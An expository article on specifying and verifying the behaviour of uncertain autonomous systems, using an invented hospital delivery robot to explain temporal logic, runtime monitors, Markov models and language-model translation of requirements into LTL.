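# Specifying and verifying acceptable, unacceptable and intermediate behaviour of uncertain autonomous systems

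## What it means to specify behaviour that varies from run to run

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to reach a goal, with little human help and in surroundings its designers could not fully predict. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones and care robots. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from automated machines such as assembly-line robots, which may run without help but work in conditions so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything they do. The paper informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements.

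Classical verification gives a yes-or-no answer, which suits a program that does the same thing every time better than it suits an autonomous machine. Worn parts, noisy sensors and incomplete information can make such a machine behave well on one run and badly on the next in what looks like the same situation. Quantitative verification deals with these systems by returning numbers, such as the probability of a safe outcome or the expected time to finish a task. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe its techniques as taking the probabilistic and timed aspects of a system into account. Before anyone can compute such a number, someone has to specify which behaviour is acceptable.

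### A robot at a doorway

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries linen along a hospital corridor and has to pass a doorway where a person may be standing. The robot should wait if somebody is there and go through once the doorway is clear. Its controller, the software that selects each next action, works from a camera and a stored map.

One execution of this system is a run, recorded as a sequence of observable states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each state records where the robot and the person are in the corridor at one moment, and how fast the robot is going. "Observable" means visible to someone watching the corridor, such as a test engineer with a ceiling camera, who may have a better view than the robot's sensors provide. A label is a true-or-false statement about a single state, such as "person in the doorway" or "robot moving". A property is a condition on a whole run, built from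 labels. The two properties that matter most at the doorway are that the robot never enters while a person is in it, and that the robot eventually gets through. Engineers usually write properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), treat a run as a function that gives the set of labels true at each point in time. Every run is infinite, and one that stops is treated as staying in its final state for ever. If a robot's battery dies in front of the doorway, its run meets the safety condition of never entering an occupied doorway, but the robot never gets through. A specification that listed only the safety condition would therefore accept a robot that never moves.

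A requirement combines a property, such as "never enters an occupied doorway", with a demand about which runs must have it. The demand may be that every run has the property or, more leniently, that a run has it with at least a stated probability. Some requirements start out as rates, and Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. They point out that it is not sensible to check this by collecting accident statistics, because unverified cars would have to drive for a very long time. Engineers instead derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together would achieve the rate.

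The specification is the document or formula that collects all this. Chance (2023) places it before verification and separate from it, and treats verification and validation together as the process of gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements. Distinguishing the two is still useful. Verification compares the robot, or a model of it, with the written requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. Suppose the staff on one ward talk in the doorway all morning. A robot that waits for the doorway to empty would pass verification against its safety requirement but would not deliver the linen until after lunch.

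Engineers often verify a model of a system. Proving properties of the real machine is infeasible for many complex systems, so they either prove properties of an abstraction that should keep the characteristics relevant to the requirements, or run large numbers of simulated tests. The resulting probabilities describe the model, and how well they apply to the real system depends on what the modeller left out.

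### Same situation, different endings

Suppose the robot approaches the doorway several times, and its initial sensor readings look the same each time. The runs can still end differently, for largely unrelated reasons.

The brake may have a worn pad. The software behaves identically in every run, and the controller commands the stop at the right moment. In most runs the pad grips, but in some it slips and the robot rolls on into the doorway.

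The camera may be noisy. A person in a white coat stands still against a white wall, and the detector registers a person in one frame and an empty doorway in the next, although nothing in the corridor has changed. If the controller happens to act on the second frame, the robot moves off.

Or the sensors may cover only part of the state. For example, a half-open door may hide a person from the robot's camera. In one run the person stays put, and in another the person steps out as the robot passes. No part has failed, and even a flawless camera in the same place would produce the same image, because two different states of the corridor look identical from there.

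The test engineer at the ceiling camera records much the same bad run in all these cases, with the robot and a person both in the doorway. A property about observable behaviour does not distinguish between the causes, nor should it when the aim is to judge acceptability. The causes matter for predicting the next run or repairing the robot. If the person was hidden, a new brake pad would not help and neither would combining several frames, but driving more slowly past half-open doors might. Similarly, Leahy and colleagues point out that the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it detects covers perception, decision and execution at once, and that each of these needs its own requirements.

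Because of this mixture, *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) calls stochastic modelling essential in robotics. Robots work among people and unknown obstacles, with imperfect sensors and actuators.

### Two meanings of "non-deterministic"

Engineers usually call a system non-deterministic if two runs that start from the same observed situation can behave differently. In formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications, a model is non-deterministic if it contains a choice with no probability attached.

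*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) defines models using a set of states X and a set of commands U. A deterministic model is a function f: X × U → X, so a state and a command determine a single next state. A non-deterministic model is a function f: X × U → 2^X, where 2^X is the collection of all sets of states, so a state and a command determine a set of possible next states but not how likely each one is. A stochastic model also specifies these likelihoods.

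A system can be non-deterministic in one sense but not the other. A brake that slips on a known fraction of stops makes the robot's behaviour vary, but a model of that brake needs only probabilities and has no non-determinism in the formal sense. Conversely, if nobody has decided whether the robot should stop for a person or merely slow down, the design model contains an open choice, although the finished robot may do the same thing every time. "Non-deterministic behaviour" is best kept for variation between runs, and "unresolved choice" for the formal notion.

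Many models contain both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices. In the model that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use, the next step from a "randomizing" state follows fixed probabilities. At other states, a scheduler chooses the next step, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Katoen, in *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*, calls the rule that settles such choices a policy, and lists "scheduler" and "adversary" as other names for it. Once a policy is fixed, only the probabilistic choices remain, and a property has a definite probability of holding. Until then, the property has a range of probabilities, one for each policy.

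Whether an engineer should report the maximum or minimum probability depends on who or what makes the open choices in reality. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), an earlier survey by the same three authors, uses probability to represent the uncertainty of the environment and non-determinism to represent decisions. If the controller makes those decisions, the maximum is informative, because the designer can pick the controller that attains it. *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots and Systems* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) accordingly reports the maximum probability that a home-care robot reaches its user, and dismisses the minimum because it describes a robot that constantly moves away from its target. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016), which also models a robotic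 assistant in a home with people, reports the minimum. The maximum describes what a good controller could achieve, while the minimum is guaranteed however the open choices are made. A "probability of success" from a model with unresolved choices is therefore incomplete unless the report states which one it is.

The worst case can also be absurd. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hit a wall. The specification includes no assumption about the walls, so a synthesis program, which tries to construct a controller from the specification, allows for walls that move and hit the robot. It reports that no controller can meet the requirement. Adding the assumption that walls stay still changes the outcome. People at a doorway are harder to model because they do move. If the model lets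 a person jump into the doorway at any instant, every controller that ever enters the doorway fails in the worst case. The model therefore needs some assumption about people, and every later claim of safety depends on that assumption.

### Chance and ignorance

Attaching a probability to a branch removes the unresolved choice, but that probability needs a source. Suppose long testing has shown how often the detector misses a person in a white coat. Only chance variation remains. Nobody can tell whether the next frame will be a miss, and further testing will not help. If the hospital then fits an untested camera, the detector still has some miss rate, quite possibly a lower one, but nobody knows what it is. This uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and Leahy and colleagues call it by its standard name, epistemic uncertainty.

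The miss rate and uncertainty about it have different remedies. Testing on more frames reduces the uncertainty without changing the rate. A better camera lowers the rate but at first increases the uncertainty. A single figure for the probability of a safe run hides this difference, because a well-measured risk and a guess can be the same number. Some newer models, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues call uncertain or robust Markov models, therefore represent uncertainty about the probabilities explicitly.

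Not knowing a rate is also slightly different from leaving a choice unresolved. The untested camera has one miss rate under given conditions, even though nobody knows it, whereas an unresolved choice can go differently at each step. A modeller who represents the unknown rate as a free choice at every step gets an overly cautious answer, sometimes by a lot.

Some events are missing from the model altogether, such as a fire door that swings shut by itself, so calculations made with the model cannot account for them. Leahy and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and regard modelling them as inherently impossible, leaving the designer to rely only on expectations about what might happen.

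### From probability one to any probability

The mathematics grew out of efforts in the 1980s to prove the correctness of randomised algorithms, programs that deliberately make random choices. Katoen dates model checking, the automatic checking of a model against a property, to 1981, and the first papers on probabilistic models to soon afterwards. Those papers dealt only with whether a property holds with probability one, which is a weaker requirement than holding in every run. If the robot and a person meet in the doorway and each repeatedly steps aside at random, they could keep picking the same side forever, so "the robot eventually gets through" does not hold in every run. But if the chance of a clash is q each time, n clashes in a row have probability qⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the property holds with probability one for any q less than one. Lehmann and Shelah's *Reasoning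 with time and chance* (1982) offered a logic for properties of this sort, in which no probability other than one appears. Katoen credits later work by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, and by Hansson and Jonsson in their 1994 logic, with making it possible to determine the probability that a formula holds. In Hansson and Jonsson's logic, an engineer can require that a response follow a request within a given time and with at least a given probability.

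### Between correct and incorrect

A probability is one of three ways for a result to lie between correct and incorrect, and confusing them leads to bad decisions.

In the worn-brake example, the robot either enters the occupied doorway or stays out in each run, so each run either violates the property or satisfies it. An intermediate value arises only across runs, as the probability that the property is satisfied. If the requirement sets a threshold for that probability, the system either meets it or does not. Morse and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a safe location in 30 seconds with a probability of 0.8.

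In one finished run, the person stepped partly aside and the robot went past slowly, almost brushing a sleeve. The ceiling camera recorded all of it, so there is no uncertainty about what happened, but the robot left the person comfortable room only to some extent. This is a degree of satisfaction, and it applies to graded requirements, which Morse and colleagues call vague requirements and place on a scale from unacceptable to completely acceptable. Official rules contain many of them. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Fixing a minimum distance always forces a yes or no, but two nearly identical runs may then receive opposite verdicts, while a close pass and a collision both count simply as failures.

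Finally, partway through a run, when the robot is waiting and the person is still in the doorway, nothing has yet established or ruled out that the robot eventually gets through. A monitor, a program that reads the run as it happens, can therefore only return an undecided verdict. The verdict may stay undecided even after the run is over if the ceiling camera failed at the crucial moment. Whether a probability meets a threshold can also be undecided, because after a short series of trials the true collision rate could still lie on either side of it.

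Knowing that a robot meets its requirement "to 0.9" therefore reveals very little about how it behaves. The robot might keep well clear of a person in nine runs out of ten and hit them in the tenth, or it might keep nine tenths of the desired distance in every run and never touch anyone. A hospital would take the first robot off the ward, but might only adjust a setting on the second.

Probability and degree can move in opposite directions. The home-care robot that Morse and colleagues study should move slowly, which is a matter of degree, and should reach its user quickly, which is a matter of probability because nobody knows where the user will be. Relaxing the speed limit gives the controller more options, so the best achievable probability of arriving in time rises or stays the same, while the degree to which the design guarantees slow movement falls or stays the same.

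Whether a verdict is undecided is independent of both probability and distance. While the robot waits at the doorway, a model may give the exact probability that it will get through, but the verdict on this run is still open. A collision settles the verdict on its own run at once, but a single collision could result from a rare fault or a common one, so the probability remains almost unknown. Even if the robot has kept a generous distance so far, the verdict on whether it gets through is open, and more distance will not settle it.

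## Writing properties that mark behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable

A hospital manager might say that the robot must never touch a person and should reach the ward within three attempts. A program cannot check either requirement against a recording until somebody has decided what the recording contains and what the words refer to. The usual steps, in order, are to choose what to observe, define the labels, restate the property in precise words, write it as a formula, and test the formula on sample runs whose verdicts people already agree on.

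### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a test rig at the doorway takes a reading from the ceiling camera and a contact strip on the robot's bumper ten times a second. Each reading is one state. A brush that lasts a twentieth of a second can fall between two readings, and the recorded run then contains no touch.

The label "touch" could mean that a person is pressing on the contact strip while the robot is moving. This definition excludes a visitor who backs into the parked robot. The hospital may or may not want that, and it is easier to ask before writing the formula. An attempt also needs a definition. It could begin when the robot sets off for the doorway and fail when the robot turns back. The label "fail" is then true only in the single state where the robot turns back, and "ward" is true whenever the robot is at the ward.

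The usual notation for the next step is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs as sequences of separate states. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) lists its four temporal operators, which combine with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Formula | True at state sᵢ when |
|---|---|---|
| always | G φ | φ is true at sᵢ and at every later state |
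| eventually | F φ | φ is true at sᵢ or at some later state |
| next | X φ | φ is true at sᵢ₊₁ |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at sᵢ or some later state, and φ is true at every state from sᵢ up to that point |

A run has the property if the formula is true at s₀. "Never touch a person" becomes G ¬touch. The three attempts are easiest to build from the last one backwards:

- A₁ = ¬fail U ward
- A₂ = ¬fail U (ward ∨ (fail ∧ X A₁))
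- A₃ = ¬fail U (ward ∨ (fail ∧ X A₂))

A₁ means the robot reaches the ward with no further failure. A₂ allows one failure on the way and A₃ allows two, so A₃ is the property the manager asked for. The X moves evaluation to the state after a recorded failure; without it, the same failure would count twice.

As intended, a sample run with two failures followed by an arrival satisfies A₃, and one with three failures followed by an arrival violates it. A run in which the battery dies during the second attempt also violates A₃, because "until" requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. The shorter formula ward ∨ X ward ∨ X X ward is incorrect because each X advances the run by one state, not one attempt, so the robot would have to arrive within two tenths of a second. Checking the formula against a recording of any normal delivery reveals the error, because the delivery takes longer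 than that.

"Until" is stricter in temporal logic than in everyday English. "The robot waits until the doorway is clear", written as wait U clear, is false if the doorway never clears, so the robot violates the formula even if it keeps waiting for a person who won't leave. The weaker version is (wait U clear) ∨ G wait, which also allows the robot to wait forever. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes a formula of this form among its standard examples.

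Some properties need a logic other than LTL. Sogokon and colleagues point out that LTL cannot express "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", because this is a claim about the runs that could branch off from each state. They use computation tree logic for this property and timed logics for deadlines in seconds. In timed logics, F carries an interval, as in F[0,60] ward. Other logics add probabilities or grades.

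### Safety, liveness and the beginnings that settle a verdict

A safety property informally requires that nothing bad ever happens. More precisely, every run that violates it has a bad beginning, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the property. For example, G ¬touch requires that the robot never touches anybody. Once the robot has touched somebody, nothing it does later can make G ¬touch true of that run, so the part of the run up to and including the touch is a bad beginning.

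A liveness property such as F ward requires that something good eventually happens. It has no bad beginnings, so no finite recording can prove it false. A recording that includes arrival at the ward is a good beginning, which proves F ward true whatever happens next.

A₃ combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. A third failure produces a bad beginning, but a robot that stands still for ever violates A₃ without producing one. If a limit of ten minutes is added, a ten-minute recording is always enough to show whether the robot met the requirement. Anyone testing a liveness requirement on real hardware will probably want such a limit.

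Sogokon and colleagues warn that industry uses the word "safety" more broadly than its formal definition allows. A safety-critical requirement may well demand that a system reach some state, which is formally a liveness property. An assessor who reads "all safety properties verified" should ask which meaning applies.

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) defines the meaning of each formula through such beginnings, which it calls definitive prefixes. Proofs checked by the Isabelle proof assistant show that the result corresponds to ordinary LTL.

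### Judging a run that has not finished

A monitor has only the part of the run recorded so far. To judge a formula on a partial run, Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a three-valued method, which *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) restates with the verdicts ⊤, ⊥ and "?". The monitor returns ⊤ if every continuation satisfies the formula, ⊥ if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. If it instead treated the recording as the whole run, it would report G ¬touch as true at the first state and might later withdraw that verdict.

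This is based on two maxims that *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) credits to Bauer and his co-authors. Impartiality forbids a definite verdict while some continuation could still overturn it. Anticipation requires a definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree on it. Treating the recording as complete violates impartiality for formulas such as G ¬touch.

The verdict "?" covers very different situations, so a four-valued version splits it in two. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) defines an open verdict as "presumably true" when the formula would hold if the run ended now, and "presumably false" when it would not.

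The table below shows six states from one invented run. The last column adds the property G(stopped → F moving), which requires the robot to move again after every stop. A three-valued monitor would return "?" wherever the table has "presumably".

| State | What happens | G ¬touch | A₃ | G(stopped → F moving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | drives towards the doorway | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |
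| s₁ | stops for a person | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false |
| s₂ | turns back, first failure | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |
| s₃ | drives through the empty doorway | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |
| s₄ | stops at the ward | presumably true | true | presumably false |
| s₅ | drives off and touches a nurse | false | true | presumably true |

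The touch at s₅ does not change the verdict on A₃, since the robot reached the ward on its second attempt. The last property never gets a definite verdict, whatever the robot does, because each stop requires a later movement and the robot can always stop again. A three-valued monitor for it would always return "?". A four-valued monitor at least shows when the robot still has to move.

Every delivery starts with the verdict "presumably false" on A₃, so this verdict does not predict the outcome. An alarm triggered by it would go off each time the robot left its charging station.

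A monitor can compute such verdicts by formula progression, which Amjad and colleagues also formalise. After each state, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At s₂, A₃ becomes A₂. A second failure would leave A₁, a third would leave "false", and arrival at any stage would leave "true".

### Patterns for common missions

Nested untils are easy to get wrong. Greenman and Saarinen studied how researchers and learners misunderstand LTL, using three written surveys and a talk-aloud study over two years. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* as evidence that translating English into LTL is hard even for experts.

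A catalogue of ready-made formulas makes properties easier to write. *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing set of 22 patterns that cover how a robot moves, what it avoids and what it reacts to. For instance, "past avoidance" requires a condition to hold before the robot enters a place, which suits the doorway.

Choosing a pattern from the catalogue also requires resolving ambiguities in the prose requirement. For example, "go to the disinfection bay and then the ward" could mean either of two patterns. A "sequence visit", F(bay ∧ F ward), allows the robot to enter the ward first, provided it later goes to the bay and then returns to the ward. An "ordered visit" adds the condition ¬ward U bay, which forbids the robot from entering the ward before the bay. If the aim is to keep dirty wheels away from patients, the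 robot needs an ordered visit.

These patterns contain no quantities. Menghi and colleagues add 22 that do, called QUARTET, for requirements such as a maximum level of risk, a time budget for returning home, or success in 95% of missions. They derived the patterns mainly from 51 requirements in research papers published between 2014 and 2019, and tested them on 21 more from 2020 and 2021. The patterns could express 20 of the 21, and 15 of those 20 could be translated into a probabilistic logic that a model checker can process. Translation is difficult partly because no existing logic covers time, space, probability and cost together. The test set is small and comes from researchers, who may phrase requirements more neatly than, for example, a hospital would.

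### Translation by language models

Requirements are usually written in prose, so several groups have used language models to translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 90% of generated LTL formulas are syntactically valid, but found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Semantic errors are more dangerous than syntax errors because they are harder to notice, and a model checker given a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning may find no violation in an unsafe plan.

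Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. When they had GPT-4o translate these directly into LTL formulas, it identified 98.5% of the necessary labels but got only 49 formulas (43.8%) right. It translated "unless" as a plain exclusion where the engineers meant "until", and "will be set" as a requirement to set the output immediately. The researchers then had the model break each requirement into a tree of nested conditions, and used fixed rules to convert the tree into LTL. This raised accuracy to 88.4%, and experts repaired the remaining 13 formulas within ten minutes. The test left out requirements with explicit times, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL cannot express them.

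Later models do better without such help. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from published software documents, five times each, and marked all 450 formulas by hand. First-try success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%. On sentences about the coloured regions and actions of a particular vehicle, Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right. Translation was the weak part in this pipeline, as the later stages hardly ever failed. The synthesis program found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements that it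 supported, and every controller met its formula.

These percentages do not carry over directly to a hospital's requirements. The larger benchmark starts from randomly generated formulas with up to nine levels of nested temporal operators, unlike anything a ward manager would ask for. Some of its English was also unreliable at first. The team inspected sentences on which every model had failed and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points. Scores can be even lower when a test prescribes the labels. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 8.3%, or 14.7% with five examples, mostly because it used labels that the given context did not define. Success in LTL may not extend to other notations. For TLA+, a related specification language, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that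 at best 26.6% of runs produced text that parsed and 8.6% passed the model checker.

Danso and colleagues found that the most common mistake on security requirements was to give a temporal operator the wrong scope. In the doorway example, this mistake would turn G(person → stop) into (G person) → stop, which requires a stop only if a person is there forever. Results improved substantially when they presented the task as completing a Python program. But even with a Python interpreter, the models sometimes misjudged whether a run satisfied a formula. An ordinary checking program should therefore do the sample-run test, using runs that a person has chosen.

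Back-translation is another safeguard. The program in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* uses fixed templates to turn each formula back into stilted English, then asks the user to confirm it. The stilted English is useful because a fluent explanation from the model that wrote the formula could repeat the model's original misreading.

### How specifications fail

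Suppose a specification requires that whenever the robot sounds its chime, the doorway eventually clears or the robot turns back, written G(chime → F(clear ∨ fail)). The model checker reports that the property holds, but a software update has renamed the chime signal, so the label "chime" is never true. An "if … then" formula holds whenever its "if" part is false, so the property holds whatever the robot does. The standard remedy is to check G ¬chime as well. If that also holds, the original result is vacuous and gives no information about what happens after a chime.

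A related mistake remains even when the trigger occurs. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test permits a manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote that override is permitted if neither condition applies, which leaves the forbidden cases unconstrained. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct. The same mistake turns "the robot may enter except when a person is there" into a formula that permits entry when the doorway is empty but doesn't forbid it when a person is there. One sample run in which the robot drives into an occupied doorway is enough to reveal the mistake, because the formula accepts the run.

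Labels can also fail when a monitor cannot observe what they describe. The ceiling camera can check "slow down if a person is behind the door", but the robot's own sensors cannot, and an on-board monitor that treats the missing information as "false" will give definite but wrong verdicts. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a run in which hidden information leads a standard monitor to return true for one property and false for another, while an extended monitor leaves both undecided. The tool in *3vLTL* (2023) handles formulas whose labels may be unknown, which can leave a verdict undecided even after the run has ended. To find such labels before deployment, engineers can record which instrument decides each label and under what conditions that instrument works.

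Conflicts between properties are harder to spot, because each property looks sensible alone. "Stay a metre away from people" and "reach the ward within ten minutes" are logically consistent, and a satisfiability checker, which searches for any run that satisfies both, will find one in which the corridor is empty. But if a person may stand in the doorway for ten minutes, no controller can guarantee both. Detecting this conflict requires a synthesis program or a model that includes people. The map can also create conflicts. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* dropped a requirement from its vehicle test that the vehicle be in the blue and green regions at once, because the two regions did not overlap.

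Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, expect conflict to be normal for the next generation of autonomous systems. In their example, a safety problem puts a factory vehicle's critical, expensive delivery at risk. A list of formulas that must all hold cannot settle such a case, so the specification has to state which property may be violated.

Sometimes a property lacks an assumption about the surroundings, as it did for the warehouse robot and its walls. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that the UK Highway Code's rule against pulling out so as to make another driver slow down is difficult to specify without some limit on what the other driver might do. Sogokon and colleagues describe the common approach of stating such assumptions as part of a contract. For the doorway, the contract could be (G F clear) → F ward, meaning that if the doorway keeps becoming clear, the robot eventually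 reaches the ward. If a model checker returns a violating run in which people behave absurdly, the contract probably lacks an assumption.

A robot can satisfy a contract by making the contract's assumption false. For example, if the contract assumes that people will leave a room, a robot that blocks the doorway satisfies it vacuously. The specification therefore also has to forbid the robot from breaking the assumptions it relies on.

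The word "reasonable" is hard to capture with any of these checks. Leahy and colleagues note that people expect one another to act reasonably but find it very hard to write down what that means for a machine. Sogokon and colleagues describe how the company Mobileye tried to define "reasonable care" for driverless cars with rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, backed by formulas for safe distances. Critics objected that the cars should aim to avoid accidents, not just avoid causing them. A more careful formula would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what duty the car has to others.

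A specification team can find out where people disagree. Human driving tests already do something similar. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that much of the testing checks whether learners interpret the rules uniformly. At the doorway, several nurses, patients and porters could watch the same recorded passes and mark each as acceptable or not. An engineer can then choose a threshold that reproduces the verdicts they agree on. For the passes they disagree about, a graded measure or an explicit decision by the hospital is more honest than a distance the programmer picked.

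### When the robot can no longer do what it should

All the properties so far describe what the robot should do while it is still able to do it. Leahy and colleagues point out that much less work specifies reasonable behaviour for when the desired behaviour is impossible. Their example is a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect that the vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as required, but the monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

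Some older systems have good fallback specifications. Sogokon and colleagues quote a requirement for European trains under which a "train trip" issues an emergency brake command that nothing may revoke until the train is at a standstill and the driver has acknowledged the trip. In LTL this is G(trip → ((brake U (standstill ∧ ack)) ∨ G brake)). The requirement specifies a trigger, a response and the condition for returning to normal. It also helps that a stationary train is usually safe.

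Stopping is less obviously safe for the delivery robot, which could block a doorway when a patient's bed has to come through. A fallback for its worn brake might instead require the robot, once a test stop takes too long, to keep to walking pace and stay out of doorways until a technician has serviced it. The trigger has to be a label the monitor can establish in time. The stopping distance measured on an empty stretch of corridor might work, but "touch" would come too late.

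A fallback needs the same tests as any other property, including the check that its trigger can occur. It also creates a new way for the robot to satisfy the specification without doing its job. If the brake test is oversensitive, the robot could spend every day in fallback, where it touches nobody but makes no deliveries. The hospital therefore needs a separate requirement that limits how often the robot may enter fallback and how long it may stay there.

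Leahy and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the trigger depends on a faulty model of the world. Car makers call the conditions that a driving system is built for, such as certain roads, times of day and weather, its operational design domain. A robot that detects it has left its domain can start a fallback, but one whose model represents the domain wrongly may carry on as before. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can tell these two situations apart. For example, the delivery robot might start its fallback at a corridor under repair if its map is up to date, but not if it is using last month's map.

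## Modelling defects, sensor noise and partial knowledge

A formula such as G ¬touch separates good runs from bad ones, but how often the bad ones occur depends on brakes, cameras and people. A model describes these as states with steps between them. For each step, the modeller chooses a probability, a range of probabilities or no probability. This choice determines which questions the modeller can answer and how much computation the answers need.

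### One attempt at the doorway

The probabilities in the doorway example are invented, like the rest of it. At each attempt, a person is present with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened at earlier attempts. The sensor misses a present person with probability 0.05 and raises a false alarm in an empty doorway with probability 0.1. The robot goes if the reading is "clear" and otherwise waits.

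| Doorway | Reading | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | clear (a miss) | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | conflict |
| person | person | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | waiting |
| empty | clear | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | safe passage |
| empty | person (a false alarm) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | waiting |

One attempt therefore ends in safe passage with probability 0.72, in conflict with probability 0.01 and in waiting with probability 0.27. "Conflict" means the robot and a person are in the doorway together, whether or not they touch.

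This model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, labels on the states, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to one. They depend only on the current state, so anything in the past that matters has to be part of that state. For example, if the robot may make three attempts, the state has to include how many it has already made.

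The chain represents sensor noise as the probability of each reading given what is really in the doorway. The proportion of "clear" readings that are wrong is less suitable because it depends on how busy the doorway is as well as on the sensor. Here that proportion is 0.01/0.73, or 1.4%, but with the same sensor in a corridor where somebody is present half the time, it would be 5.3%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, condition on the true state for a similar reason. A new controller may take a machine into different situations without changing the probability of a given reading in a given situation.

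### Defects that last

In the simplest model of the worn brake, every stop has the same chance of slipping. This suits a fault that comes and goes at random, but a worn pad stays worn. The model therefore needs a fault state, meaning that the robot's state records whether the pad is good or worn and the robot behaves differently in each case.

Suppose a robot's pad never slips when good, slips on a tenth of stops when worn, and wears out with probability 0.001 per delivery. After 500 deliveries without a service, the pad is worn with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39, so the robot slips at the next stop with probability of about 0.039. A simpler model that gives every stop a slip probability of 0.039 gives the same result for that stop, but underestimates how often one robot slips repeatedly. If the robot does slip, its pad must be worn, so the probability of a slip at the following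 stop rises to 0.1.

Faults can also share a cause. A low battery might both weaken the brake and dim the camera's lamp. Multiplying the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would then greatly underestimate the chance of both failing together. Adding "battery low" to the state solves this.

Each part that may be either good or faulty can double the number of states in a model, so ten such parts give up to 1,024 combinations before the model includes the robot's position. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends a method that avoids building the combined model. In its example, a sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. If that holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that holds, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. Together, the three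 separate proofs establish that the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7 in the whole system. Engineers could treat a camera, a controller and a brake in the same way, provided each part's guarantee supplies what the next part's proof assumes.

### Probability or unresolved choice

A modeller can give a branch a probability if the event has a stable frequency under stated conditions and somebody can estimate it. Sensor misses and pad wear usually meet these conditions. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* also treats the presence of humans as probabilistic, along with noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. This is reasonable for whether somebody is standing in the doorway when the robot arrives, but less so for what that person does next, because people react to the robot. Once the staff learn that it always stops, they may start stepping in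 front of it, which would make a frequency measured in the first week out of date.

A model should leave open decisions unresolved, without probabilities. It should do the same for behaviour with no stable frequency and for outcomes that depend on details the modeller left out, such as the order in which two software processes run. Assigning a probability of 0.5 for lack of a better estimate is a stronger assumption than it looks. Over a hundred runs, it makes it practically impossible for a visitor to step out every time, whereas an unresolved choice allows it.

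In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, a robot on a grid may choose "east", which moves it with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. A Markov chain is an MDP with only one action in each state.

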